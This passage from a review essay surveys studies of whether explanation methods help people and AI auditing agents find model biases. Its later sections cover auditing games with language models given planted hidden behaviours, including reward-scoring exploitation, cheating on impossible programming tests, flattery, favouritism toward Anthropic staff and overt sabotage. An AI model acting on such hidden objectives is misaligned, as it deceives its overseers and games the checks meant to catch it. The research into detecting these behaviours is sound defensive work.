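The study is more informative about how people misread explanations. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant couldn't explain the spike at 38 but still concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly. Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The agreement only showed that the model had learned the fault in the data. SHAP had described the model correctly,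 and the participant took that as a reason to trust a faulty model.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the attributes' names to make the least important attributes look the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready for deployment, and few mentioned any suspicion. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings, so results from novices may understate what experts can do.

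### The same fault with a baseline

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested the faulty ages again and added the missing comparison with people who saw no explanations. Of 80 online workers, 20 saw only the model's predictions. The other 60 were split into three groups, which also saw explanations from SHAP, a GAM or LIME. Each question showed charts covering 1,000 people in the data, and the worker had to decide whether the data contained the fault. Workers practised on 15 questions, with feedback after every five, and then answered 15 more without feedback.

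| Information shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Predictions only | 40.7% |
| LIME | 48.0% |
| GAM | 64.4% |
| SHAP | 67.4% |

People who saw SHAP or the GAM did significantly better than the baseline group, who saw only predictions, by 27 and 24 points. This is one of the clearest positive results from a study with a proper comparison group. These gains may slightly overstate the benefit, because the baseline group did surprisingly badly. If half of the datasets had the fault, guessing would have scored 50%, and SHAP would have beaten it by 17 points. The practice questions also taught people what to look for, so the study shows that explanations can help people recognise a fault they know about.

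The charts contained more information than people used. A classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on the SHAP explanations answered every question correctly, while people got about a third wrong.

In a second experiment, workers had to say whether a model's output would rise if a particular attribute increased, which is closer to asking about the direction of a bias. LIME was the best method this time, with 69.4% correct answers, compared with 48.6% for no explanation and 41.4% for SHAP. A team that chose SHAP because it did well with the faulty ages would have made a poor choice for this task.

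### Recommending a biased model

Adebayo and colleagues ran two studies in which people made a decision that practitioners face. In the first, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly et al., 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for an imaginary company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions, and attribution maps from one of the gradient-based methods described earlier, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

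With maps from the simple gradient or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most testers who saw maps of the biased model said that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but the ratings varied widely, and some testers still recommended the biased model. The maps had scored well on an automatic comparison with the right answer, so the problem was that some testers saw the highlighted background and still did not reject the model.

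Testers were much firmer about a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three methods. They based this decision mostly on the model's predictions. Checking predictions works when a model makes obvious mistakes, but a model that relies on a spurious signal can be right about every photograph that contains the signal. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may have relied on the predictions because they already knew something about dogs, and might behave differently with unfamiliar images.

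The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues was larger and included a baseline group that saw only predictions. Its 200 participants included 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field. The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants again rated dog breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The table gives the median ratings.

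| Explanation | Sound model, unwarned | Sound model, warned | Biased model, unwarned | Biased model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept-based explanations rejected the biased model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user does not know about the signal. That conclusion is fair if an effective method must get people to reject the model, since a median of 3 would not stop anyone from releasing it.

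However, the explanations had some effect on unwarned people. Their median rating of the biased model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the median for the sound model stayed at 4, so these methods seem to have helped people tell the models apart. Training-example ranking lowered the median for both models to 3, which suggests it made people warier without showing them which model was biased. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to measure these effects well.

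The warning did not help people who saw only predictions, without explanations. It lowered their median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 and left their median rating of the biased model at 4.

### A grid of pictures as the baseline

A list of predictions is a weak baseline, because a practitioner could arrange the same information more usefully. Sixt and colleagues gave their baseline group a grid of 50 Two4Two pictures in five columns, sorted by the model's score. The columns ran from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky, through "unsure", to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. Participants who compared the columns could see the animals become redder or rounder from one side to the other.

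They compared this grid with counterfactual and concept-based explanations. The counterfactual explanations came from a network that can run in reverse, turning its internal features back into a picture. They shifted those features to raise or lower the score and displayed the results, so each row showed one animal gradually changing. The concept-based explanations showed groups of pictures with highlighted regions that an automatic method had linked to the same concept.

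Participants, all online workers with academic degrees, judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, so guessing would score 50%. They watched three short training videos, had to pass comprehension tests, and earned a 40p bonus for each correct answer. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and tests in advance, which prevented them from choosing whichever analysis gave the best result.

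A preliminary study checked that the grid did not make the task too easy. Of the 43 people whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did. The main study collected 240 responses. After excluding people who had copied answers or seriously misunderstood the task, the researchers analysed 192.

| Attribute | Right answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
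|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactuals was not statistically significant (p = 0.44). However, counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, which the grid often failed to reveal, but also led more people to think wrongly that the background was relevant (about 21%, compared with 4% of those who saw the grid). Both differences were significant after correction for multiple tests, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

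The people who saw concepts would have done better by guessing. More than 80% of them thought that the background mattered. This result may not apply to every bias, because Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures so that attributes such as colour and shape overlap. A hospital tag occupies its own corner of an X-ray and would be easier to identify. The design was more favourable to the counterfactuals, since the researchers had confirmed beforehand that there was room to improve on the grid.

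### Participants' reasons for their answers

Sixt and colleagues also asked people to justify each answer. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One person who used the grid noticed blue animals of both kinds and decided that colour could not matter: "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Another participant, who saw counterfactuals, wrote that "Peeky is more likely to be blue in colour" and accepted that there were exceptions. This participant was right to allow for exceptions, because a bias shifts a model's decisions without determining all of them.

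The false alarms about the background had a different cause. The network also changed the background very slightly to change the score. On the scale the researchers used for attributes, the background typically changed by 0.045 within a row, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour and 0.662 for leg position. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing the background change, nine dismissed it as too small to matter and 12 thought it made the background relevant. Those 12 account for nearly all of the group's 13 wrong answers about the background. A label giving the size of each change might have prevented many of these mistakes.

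People who saw concepts often expected the method to highlight a relevant attribute completely and consistently. One complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted", when only the legs and spine should have been. Another realised that a highlighted animal could mean its colour, shape or rotation mattered, but had no way to tell which.

Fourteen people said the grid confused them because the model was unsure about some animals whose legs clearly showed which kind they were. These comments suggest that training could help as much as a better method, particularly if it teaches people to expect exceptions.

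### Separating explanations from prior beliefs

People can also give the right answer without relying on the explanation. Someone who assumes that every hiring model discriminates against women will correctly report that bias in any model that has it, whatever the explanation shows. Psychologists use "belief bias" to mean judging a statement by whether it fits what one already believes, rather than by its logic. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) showed that belief bias can change which explanation method appears to be best.

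The study used models that answer questions about short Wikipedia passages by picking out words from the passage. Online workers predicted which words a model would pick and saw its real answer after each attempt. A good model usually gave sensible answers, while a poor one looked for the last word of the question and picked its first appearance in the passage. Asked when the Latin version of "Norman" was first recorded, the poor model would answer "recorded".

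| Model | No explanation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Poor | 16% | 69% | 58% |

The figures are the share of the model's answers that people predicted correctly, excluding each person's first 15 attempts, which González and colleagues treated as practice. A study of the good model alone would have favoured Integrated Gradients. With the poor model, whose answers people could not predict from common sense, the simple gradient was better by 11 points. People without explanations never worked out the poor model's rule. They predicted the true answer for 48% of its questions, although they repeatedly saw that the model did not give the true answer.

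The result was similar when workers had to choose the better of two models. When the alternative was the poor model, they chose correctly 95% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 89% with the simple gradient, not a significant difference. When the alternative was a mediocre model, they chose correctly 52% of the time with Integrated Gradients, barely better than chance, and 85% with the simple gradient. Workers using Integrated Gradients complained in half of their comments that the highlighted words were irrelevant. The maps may still have been faithful, and an expert might have learned more from them.

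This casts some doubt on demonstrations that use an absurd model, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. People can easily see that snow is a bad reason, but the same method might fail when the fault looks more reasonable.

González and colleagues suggest including models of different quality and adding misleading sentences that fool a model but not a person. When they added such sentences with the good model, people using the simple gradient predicted its answers correctly 49% of the time, down from 79%. Those people gave the true answer more often than the model's answer, which suggests that they were relying on their own knowledge. Researchers can also use invented subjects that nobody has beliefs about, such as medicines for aliens or the animals of Two4Two. Giving people more time may help, since people rely more on their beliefs when they hurry, and online workers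 have a financial reason to hurry.

A study of hiring models could apply the same idea by including one model that favours men, one that favours women and one that ignores sex. People would then have to use the explanations to tell the models apart. Asking people to predict a model's answers is less useful for this purpose, because in the Wikipedia task they could have succeeded by copying the highlighted words without knowing why the model chose them.

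### Recruiters, job seekers and a fairness dashboard

Some recent tools are for people with no technical background. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested one of them, a dashboard called FairAware, with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. FairAware displays the results of an algorithm that suggests vacancies to candidates. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases related to age, gender and fluency in the local language.

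Most of what FairAware displays comes from comparing the algorithm's outputs. One of its four measures is the rate at which a group receives suggestions, divided by the rate for the most favoured group. Another is how often the suggestion would change if a candidate's sex or another sensitive attribute were different. FairAware combines the four measures into an overall score for each group, and users can set the weight of each measure. The tool is therefore closer to a well-organised baseline than to an explanation of the algorithm's internal workings.

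Participants chose the attribute they considered most important and named the group that suffered the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers, and their years of experience made no difference.

People who understood the measures better were no more likely to succeed. Even after using the dashboard, people had a median score of only 43% on a test of how it worked. Participants who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, and successful participants were somewhat younger. The link with time does not prove that extra time would help everyone, because careful people may both take longer and make fewer mistakes.

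Verheyden and colleagues think that people could find the bias without understanding it because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups have the worst scores. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but fixing the bias requires knowing what causes the difference. The dashboard has a page for this, with a diagram of how the attributes relate. Only ten people used that page when the researchers asked what else might have influenced the bias.

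People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their test scores, with a correlation of only 0.26. The ratings were more closely related to previous familiarity with fairness measures, with a correlation of 0.51. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, confidence was a better guide: people's confidence that they understood the charts had a correlation of 0.49 with how accurately they read them. An organisation that let its most confident employees judge an algorithm with FairAware could easily choose the wrong people. Because everyone used FairAware, we also can't tell from the study how many would have found the bias in a plain table of suggestion rates.

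### How many people a study needs

Small studies can only detect large benefits. Suppose that researchers want to know whether counterfactuals help people to find the colour bias, and that each person gives one answer, right or wrong. If p₁ is the success rate with the baseline and p₂ the rate with the explanation, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

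The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the rates Sixt and colleagues observed, 59.2% and 82.3%, the formula gives 57 people per group, so their groups of 71 and 62 were large enough.

Detecting an improvement of only five points in the success rate, from 59.2% to 64.2%, would require about 1,480 people per group. A ten-point improvement would require about 360, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number needed. With groups as large as those of Sixt and colleagues, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it is about 22 points or more. The explanation may still be moderately useful when such a study finds no significant difference.

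Testing several attributes requires even more participants. With eight tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.00625, and detecting even the large improvement in finding the colour bias would require 93 people per group instead of 57. Researchers also have to recruit extra people because some responses will be unusable; Sixt and colleagues excluded a fifth of theirs.

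They estimated that comparing one kind of explanation with the baseline would cost about £1,400. If that pays for 80 people in each group, as in their own study, each person costs £8.75. Detecting a five-point improvement would then take about 3,700 recruits, allowing for exclusions, and cost roughly £32,000. Asking each person about several models reduces the number of recruits needed. In the study of faulty ages, for example, 20 people per group answered 15 test questions each. But those 300 answers per group give less information than answers from 300 different people, because somebody who misreads one chart will probably misread the next.

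## Testing with AI agents in place of people

People are expensive to test, and they can take a given test only once, because they know the answer after researchers reveal the planted bias. Software has neither problem, so researchers have tried several substitutes for human testers, from small models trained to do one user's task to AI agents, which are language models that can call tools and work through problems in many steps.

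### Simulated users

Chen and colleagues ran their study of the faulty ages partly to check a cheaper test, SimEvals, which replaces the participant with a machine learning model called the simulated user. The researchers generate many examples of the task, each with the material a participant would see and the right answer. For the faulty ages, they drew many samples from the census data, put the fault into some of them, trained a model on each sample and computed its explanations. They then trained the simulated user to answer from this material and measured its accuracy on new examples. If the simulated user does well with SHAP and badly with LIME, SHAP's explanations probably contain information about the fault that LIME's lack.

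For two other tasks, the table compares people with simulated users trained on 1,000 examples. The human results for the first task come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The Anchors method explains an output with a short if-then rule.

| Task | Information shown | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
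| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Say whether the output would rise if an attribute increased | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME was the best method for both people and simulated users on these tasks. The simulated users also reproduced the human result for the faulty ages.

Simulated users let researchers test a study's design before they pay participants. The simulated user detected the faulty ages with 63.2% accuracy when given SHAP explanations for one person in the census data, 84% for ten people and 99.8% for a hundred, so Chen and colleagues gave their human participants charts covering 1,000 people. They also tested saliency maps on models trained with wrong labels. The simulated user scored between 50% and 65% with the maps and over 95% with the predictions alone, which fits Adebayo and colleagues'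 finding that human testers mostly used the predictions to reject such models.

A simulated user's high score shows that the explanation contains the information, but people may still overlook or misread it. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues told participants that a positive importance score for a piece of furniture's length meant that its length contributed to a high price. Many wrongly concluded that making the item longer would raise the price. A simulated user receives no instructions, so testing with one cannot reveal this kind of mistake. It may also be able to use explanations that are too complex for people.

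A low score is stronger evidence against an explanation method, although the simulated user may just learn poorly. When Chen and colleagues used a different type of model as the simulated user, its accuracy with LIME was no better than chance after 16 examples but reached 99.6% after 64. Simulated users also learn from the right answers, so they cannot show whether people would find a bias without a hint.

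### Language models as study participants

Researchers can give a language model the same instructions and explanations they would give a person, so it needs no training for the task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici et al., 2024) repeated one human study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models, which reproduced most of the study's conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations on a larger scale, but recommends using them to decide which human studies are worth running, not to replace those studies.

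*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It adapted five human studies for 14 models and compared each model's ranking of the explanations with people's. The average rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

The study closest to a practitioner's work gave less certain results. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used one of three dashboards to edit the training data of a medical prediction model and make it more accurate. One dashboard described the data, one explained the model, and the third did both and worked best. The language models' average correlation with the human ranking of the dashboards was 0.57, and two Claude models had correlations of −0.50. Three dashboards can be ranked in six ways, and half of those rankings give a correlation of at least 0.5, so a single model's agreement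 could easily be luck. Some models also handled the task badly. In a sample of 420 fourth attempts, 21% contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt, and fewer than 10% improved on the best result so far.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a substitute can rank explanations correctly even though its scores are wrong. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average scores with explanations i and j, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the amounts by which the substitute's scores differ from them. The substitute is certain to get the order right if

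|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

Chen and colleagues' results for the second task illustrate this. The simulated user overestimated people's scores by 11.7 points with no explanation, 23.5 with SHAP and 30.3 with LIME. People scored 20.8 points lower with LIME than with no explanation. The simulated user's error was 18.6 points larger with LIME, which was not enough to reverse that order. People also scored 7.2 points lower with SHAP than with no explanation, but the simulated user's error was 11.8 points larger with SHAP, so it scored higher with SHAP. The 7.2-point difference between people's scores was not statistically significant, so it is unclear which order is right. Substitutes are most useful when differences are large, but researchers seldom know beforehand whether a difference will be large.

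Running the language models more often can make their rankings stable, but a stable ranking can still differ from people's. Kenny and colleagues found that about 100 samples were usually enough for a stable ranking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which covers human studies more generally, found that agreement between agents and people about which effects were significant was limited and inconsistent, and that larger models did not reliably do better.

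### From human teams to agents

The tests described so far ask someone to use a particular explanation for a set task. In an auditing game, testers get a model and a set of tools, and have to find out what is wrong with the model. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 using a language model with a planted objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

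This shows that people can find a planted objective nobody has described to them. But three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. To measure what one tool contributed, the organisers would have needed to run the game again without it, and they couldn't reuse the same teams because those teams already knew the answer.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents, because human audits take time and are hard to validate. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, an agent investigated the same model with tools similar to the human teams'. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, according to a summary of the work. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten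 behaviours planted in the paper's other test models.

Researchers can repeat an agent's audit as often as their budget allows. *Distill to Detect* (2026), for example, ran 30 sessions on each model, with no information carried over between sessions. It counted a session as a success only if the agent's report named the specific planted preference, such as a preference for owls.

### Pando's car buyers

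An explanation tool may seem to help only because the tester failed to ask the model the right questions. If asking the model would have revealed its bias, a tool that reveals the same bias adds nothing. The test in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by varying the model's descriptions of itself.

They trained small language models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. In one version, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. Each description gives ten attributes: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior, condition, year, horsepower, fuel economy, number of seats and price. The rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of them. A one-attribute rule might recommend every used car and no new ones, while a two-attribute rule might recommend used cars under $30,000 and new cars under $60,000. A rule that depends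 on a car's brand has the same form as one that depends on a job applicant's sex.

Zhong and colleagues trained three kinds of model. The first learned only to answer yes or no. The second also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because the car is used". The third learned to give a false reason instead, based on a second rule that shared no attributes with the real one. They trained 20 models for each combination of the three kinds, four rule sizes and three decisions (cars, films and policy violations), 720 models in total.

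For each test model, an AI agent saw ten cases with the model's answers, sometimes along with one tool's output for those cases. The agent wrote down the rule it thought the model was using, and a second language model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of new cases in which the second model's answer matched the test model's.

Two of the tools, the simple gradient and relevance patching (RelP), were feature attribution methods. RelP changes how the gradient passes back through the network so that it traces the output more accurately. The other white-box tools included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which maps the connections between a model's internal features. The black-box alternative was to ask the test model for its reasons.

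| Information added to the ten answers | No self-explanation | True self-explanation | False self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

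When the models' self-explanations were true, asking for them worked best. RelP still improved on the ten answers alone, but a practitioner who could ask the model would not have needed it. When the self-explanations were missing or false, the two attribution methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools did not reliably help. The agent did slightly worse with false self-explanations than with the ten answers alone.

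The outputs for one car suggest why the tools differed. The model's rule was to recommend used cars, and it recommended a used white BMW from 2016. RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80), and the lowest to colour (0.91). One sparse autoencoder tool listed features for car models, the BMW brand and the condition of items. These features respond when a description mentions those topics, whether or not they affect the decision.

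Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern across 80 car models. Whether an attribute was in the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores and 19% in the gradient's, but at most 2.3% for the other tools they analysed. Attribution did better here than in the image tests where methods highlighted a watermark regardless of the model's training. But the task was also easier, because each attribute had its own words in the description and the agent could compare ten cases.

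### What counts as a gain

Attribution would help someone looking for a bias more than a gain of 3 to 5 points suggests. To predict a model's answers, the agent had to find both the right attributes and the exact thresholds, such as the price at which the answer changes from yes to no, but a practitioner often needs only the attribute. For models without self-explanations, 90% of the attributes the agent named with RelP were in the rule, compared with 69% when it had only the ten answers. With RelP, the agent also found 74% of the attributes in the rules, up from 59%.

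Other features of the test make the tools look more useful than they might be in practice. The agent could not choose its ten cases, whereas a practitioner who can query the model could change one attribute at a time. More data would also have reduced the need for a tool. RelP's lead over the answers alone was about 10 points with three answers instead of ten, and it shrank as the number of answers grew.

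The agent could also have achieved part of the gain by making better use of the same ten answers. Zhong and colleagues wrote a conventional program that generated 200,000 small decision trees, kept those that agreed with the ten answers, and took a majority vote. Without access to the models' internal workings, the program scored 78.5% on the models with false self-explanations, almost the same as the agent with RelP. However, the program had an advantage because it was designed with the knowledge that the rule was a decision tree.

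Zhong and colleagues also used Claude Code, a programming agent, to try to improve their agent automatically. This took about 25 hours and $600 for 78 versions, and the best was only one to two points more accurate than the agent with RelP. All of these results come from models with two billion parameters and simple rules, so they may not hold for large models with more complicated biases.

### The limit on what a white-box tool can add

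Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any white-box tool can improve predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2).

The gain is the difference between the tester's best possible accuracy with the tool and without it. I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the tester already knows from the earlier answers, the model's stated reasons and the new case. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss provides about 0.69 nats. If a tool adds 0.02 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

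The proof starts from the tester's best strategy, which is to predict "yes" whenever its probability is at least one half. If p is the probability of "yes" without the tool and q is the probability after seeing its output, the average gain in accuracy is at most the average of |q − p|. By Pinsker's inequality, |q − p| is at most √(K/2), where K measures how far the new probabilities diverge from the old ones. The average of K is I, and the square root is concave, so the average gain is at most √(I/2).

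In a hypothetical example, the gain in accuracy comes very close to the limit. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to approve or refuse a loan. A tool then raises the tester's estimate of the probability of approval to 60% in half of the cases and lowers it to 40% in the other half. The tester's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10 percentage points. The tool has provided 0.0201 nats of information, which limits the gain to 10.03 points.

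A tool can also provide information without improving accuracy. Suppose the tester already puts the chance of approval at 90%, and the tool changes it to 95% or 85%, equally often. The limit on the gain in accuracy is about 8.5 points, but the actual gain is zero because the tester predicts approval either way.

The limit applies to a tester who makes perfect use of all the available information, which real testers do not. If the ten answers are enough to work out the rule but a person fails to do so, a tool that displays the rule helps that person a great deal, even though it adds no information in the mathematical sense. A practitioner's uplift can therefore exceed the limit, and a tool may be worth having even if it only makes known facts easier to see.

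### AuditBench

Pando's agents had a fixed set of cases and could not ask their own questions, whereas AuditBench gives agents more freedom. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, building four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers. Others depend on the topic or the user, including opposition to specific AI laws, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The models did not readily disclose these behaviours.

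The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each audit, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model in each of 13 conditions, for a total of more than 11,000, which would be impractical with human investigators.

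The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone. Simple black-box tools, which offer other ways of prompting the model, made almost no difference (34.5% to 35.0%). The same tools worked much better when a second language model used them to generate many varied prompts. With the three versions of this setup, the agent succeeded in 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% of audits.

White-box tools helped with only some models. In the group that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In a second group, the rate was about 34% with or without them. In the other two, which Sheshadri and colleagues built to be harder to audit, the rate was nearly 4 points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. The groups differed in training method, which also strongly affected how well the tools worked in Szablewski and colleagues' tests. Activation oracles were among the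 more useful tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens did little overall. Honesty steering reduced the success rate across all models to 22.3%.

A tool with a poor average can still help a lot in particular cases. In one group, the agent found the opposition to AI laws in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for regulation and criticism of government. It did better still with activation oracles (14 of 16) and with two of the automated black-box tools (15 of 16 each). None of the white-box tools helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, but with one black-box tool it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits in one group and 14 of 16 in another.

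AuditBench's success rates do not measure false alarms, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty and every model had a planted behaviour. Some of these behaviours may also be too weak to find. *AuditBench* reports that all 56 models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did, but the collection also includes versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of those versions and found that only seven showed their behaviour in more than half of their responses to relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. If an agent finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be the weak behaviour rather than a bad tool.

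### Why good evidence may not help the agent

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues directly scored how informative the outputs were about the planted behaviour. Some tools that scored well did not help the agent. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it.

The agent often failed to use tools properly. In two thirds of the audits that offered one black-box tool, the agent never used it. An automated version of this tool reliably exposed some behaviours, but with the ordinary version the agent succeeded on them only about 15% of the time. Automation helped because the agent no longer had to decide when to use the tool or think of good prompts for it.

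Tools could also distract the agent from better lines of inquiry. In one condition, it could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had held with the test model. The summaries raised its success at finding a tendency to agree with users who were wrong from 17 of 64 audits with chat alone to 41. But they lowered its success at finding a planted concern for animal welfare from 60 of 64 to 37. Agents with the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. Honesty steering caused a similar problem because it often made models report faults they did not have.

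Finally, the agent sometimes saw relevant evidence but didn't work out what it meant. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the tests provided. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. The agent also misinterpreted evidence in plain text. When the Petri summaries described a model that became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for flattery.

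A more capable agent might avoid some of these mistakes. But in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger agent on behaviours that nobody had planted, and found that three white-box tools that had helped in earlier auditing games did not improve its performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for reading models' internal workings, describes making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge.

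### From an agent's uplift to a person's

People make some of the same mistakes as these agents. For example, irrelevant details misled some users of Sixt and colleagues' counterfactuals. If a tool produces so much irrelevant material that it misleads an agent, it could well mislead a busy engineer too. But people also make mistakes for reasons of their own, such as expecting a relevant attribute to fit every picture, and a test with agents may not reveal those mistakes.

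An agent can also use explanations that no person would read. Zhong and colleagues had to cut the output of the circuit-tracing tool in Pando to about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a long novel, to fit it into the agent's input. But a chart that an engineer understands at a glance may be hard for an agent to use.

Some researchers now design explanations for agents. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had programming agents invent new kinds of statistical model and describe each fitted model in text. They scored interpretability as the share of questions about the model's behaviour that a language model could answer from the text alone. Access to the resulting models improved four data-analysis agents' scores on a set of research questions by 8% to 73%. No people took part in the interpretability tests, so a high score does not show that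 a practitioner would understand the descriptions.

Uplift also depends on what the tester can do without the tool. An agent that can hold hundreds of conversations may find a bias by chance that a person with only an afternoon would miss. In that case, the tool would help the person more. An experienced radiologist, though, might suspect a hospital tag immediately and gain less from the tool than an agent that knows little about X-rays. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that even two runs with the same agent may not be comparable if the agent receives different background material.

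Results from agents are therefore best used to decide which tools to test on people. A tool that greatly helps agents on many kinds of test model is worth a human study. One that never helps them is a weaker candidate, though it might still help people if the agents struggled with its format. To check how well the results carry over to people, researchers could give a small group of practitioners the same test models and tools, and see whether the largest differences between tools are the same.

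The difference between a person's uplift and an agent's matters less when the practitioner leaves much of the audit to an agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this arrangement at Anthropic with five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company openly, and two were harmless. One person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. Unlike AuditBench, the test included harmless models to check for false alarms, but two are far too few to estimate the false-alarm rate.

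## Testing on biases that nobody planted

Natural biases, unlike planted ones, don't come with a known answer, so if an explanation highlights a hospital tag, somebody has to confirm independently that the model relies on it.

This makes natural biases awkward to use in tests. A practitioner could run such a check without an explanation if it is easy, unless she would never have thought of the tag. When no check is possible, an explanation may be the only evidence, but nobody can tell whether it is right.

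### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary use and runs experiments to discover its cause. It has four stages:

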